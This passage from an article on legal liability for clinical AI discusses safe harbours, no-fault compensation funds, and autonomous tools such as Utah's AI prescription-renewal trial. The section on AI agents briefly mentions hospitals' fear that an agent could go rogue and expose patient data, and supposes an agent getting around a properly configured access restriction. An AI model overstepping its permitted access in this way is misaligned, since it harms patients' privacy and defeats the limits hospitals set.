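California has enacted a narrower rule, AB 316, which has applied since January 1, 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't use the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers hospitals as well as developers. A hospital can still argue that the tool did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

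### Safe harbours for careful hospitals

A *safe harbour* protects an organisation from liability if it follows a specified standard. The Texas law HB 149 has a safe harbour for organisations that substantially comply with a federal framework for managing AI risks, but it applies to penalties sought by the attorney general, not to patients' lawsuits. An Ohio law of 2018 goes further for data breaches, giving companies a defence to some private lawsuits if their security programme follows a recognised framework.

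A patient's lawyer can currently use a poor test result against a hospital, which discourages hospitals from testing. A safe harbour would remove this disincentive by protecting hospitals that test a tool, act on the results and keep monitoring it. More hospitals might then do so, and they would know in advance how much testing is enough.

A safe harbour could lead hospitals to aim for the paperwork instead of the result. The Joint Commission's AI certification covers a hospital's management, not its individual tools, so a safe harbour based on it could protect a hospital whose alert misses most cases. Standards also become outdated quickly. A fixed safe harbour would restore the complete defence that the court in *Darling* refused to give hospitals for following common practice, and patients would bear the harm caused by an outdated standard.

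Under a better version, courts would presume that the hospital took reasonable care, and the patient could rebut this with evidence such as ignored complaints or an untested update. The presumption would apply to each tool separately. It could still favour large hospitals, because a 25-bed hospital may be unable to afford the tests. The rule would therefore need to count testing that a group of hospitals did together.

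### No-fault funds

A *no-fault fund* compensates injured people without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. Congress created the US vaccine injury program in 1986. A tax on each vaccine dose funds it, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Virginia and Florida have similar funds for certain severe birth injuries. A fund for clinical AI would help most when a hidden flaw injures a patient even though every clinician acted reasonably, because the patient may currently recover nothing.

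A hypothetical compensation fund for CT software covers 1,000 hospitals. Each hospital reads 2,000 head scans a year, and the software misses five bleeds at each, or 5,000 in total. Radiologists catch most of these in time. If one miss in 100 leads to a disability that a flag would have prevented, 50 people qualify for compensation each year. At an average of $2 million each, the fund needs $100 million a year, or $50 per scan. If the rate is one in 1,000, it needs $5 per scan. Nobody has measured the rate well enough to choose between these figures.

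The fund would still have to decide whether the software caused the injury, which is hard because patients with brain bleeds often do badly even with prompt care. The vaccine program deals with this partly through a table of injuries. If a listed injury appears within a set time, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. A table for AI could list, for example, a missed bleed followed by surgery within 24 hours. The fund would then pay some people whom the software did not harm, but this would be much cheaper than holding trials.

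If a compensation fund charged developers a flat fee per scan, careful and careless developers would pay the same, so the fee would do little to prevent injuries. The fee could instead rise with the number of claims against each product, as employers' premiums for workplace injury insurance often do. Most such funds limit lawsuits in exchange for quick payment, so legislators would have to decide whether a patient could still sue a hospital that ignored its own test results.

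### AI agents and tools that act alone

These schemes mostly assume that a clinician makes the final decision, but AI agents weaken that assumption. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI describes a standoff between hospitals and AI companies. According to Tanner, the hospitals fear that an agent could "go rogue", act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. Clinicians also may not know why an agent made a particular decision.

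The hospital decides which records an agent can open and whether it can place orders, while the AI company trains the model and can change its behaviour with an update. Under a rule that puts liability on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, the hospital should pay when it gave a scheduling agent unnecessary access to psychiatric notes, and the AI company should pay when the agent got around a properly configured restriction. A contract can divide the cost this way, but only if both sides can tell from the logs which of the two happened.

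The case for holding the developer liable is stronger for tools that work without a clinician, because nobody at the hospital reviews the output. The developer of IDx-DR, one such tool, has already agreed to accept liability.

Utah is testing a similar arrangement. In a trial the state announced in January 2026, AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, except those for controlled drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. That review will probably expose a common fault but not a rare one. If the AI made a serious error in one renewal out of 100, doctors would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one among the first 250. If it made one in 1,000, the chance would be about 22%.

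Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance, which Anderson sees as a sign that more technology companies may accept some shared liability. Anderson also said Utah was considering rules on shared liability. The insurance gives an injured patient a better chance of being paid, and an insurer has had to put a price on the risk. But a liability policy usually pays only when the insured company is liable, and courts have not decided what counts as careless treatment by software. They could compare the AI with a reasonable doctor renewing the same prescription. The AMA's November 2026 statement, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, distinguishes AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine, which fits awkwardly with insuring software against malpractice.

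The trial is also a limited guide for hospitals, because renewing a stable patient's blood pressure prescription is much less risky than deciding who has sepsis. A developer willing to insure the first may not find affordable cover for the second. A hospital that buys an autonomous tool should check whether the developer's policy covers decisions the AI makes alone or only those made by the developer's own doctors.
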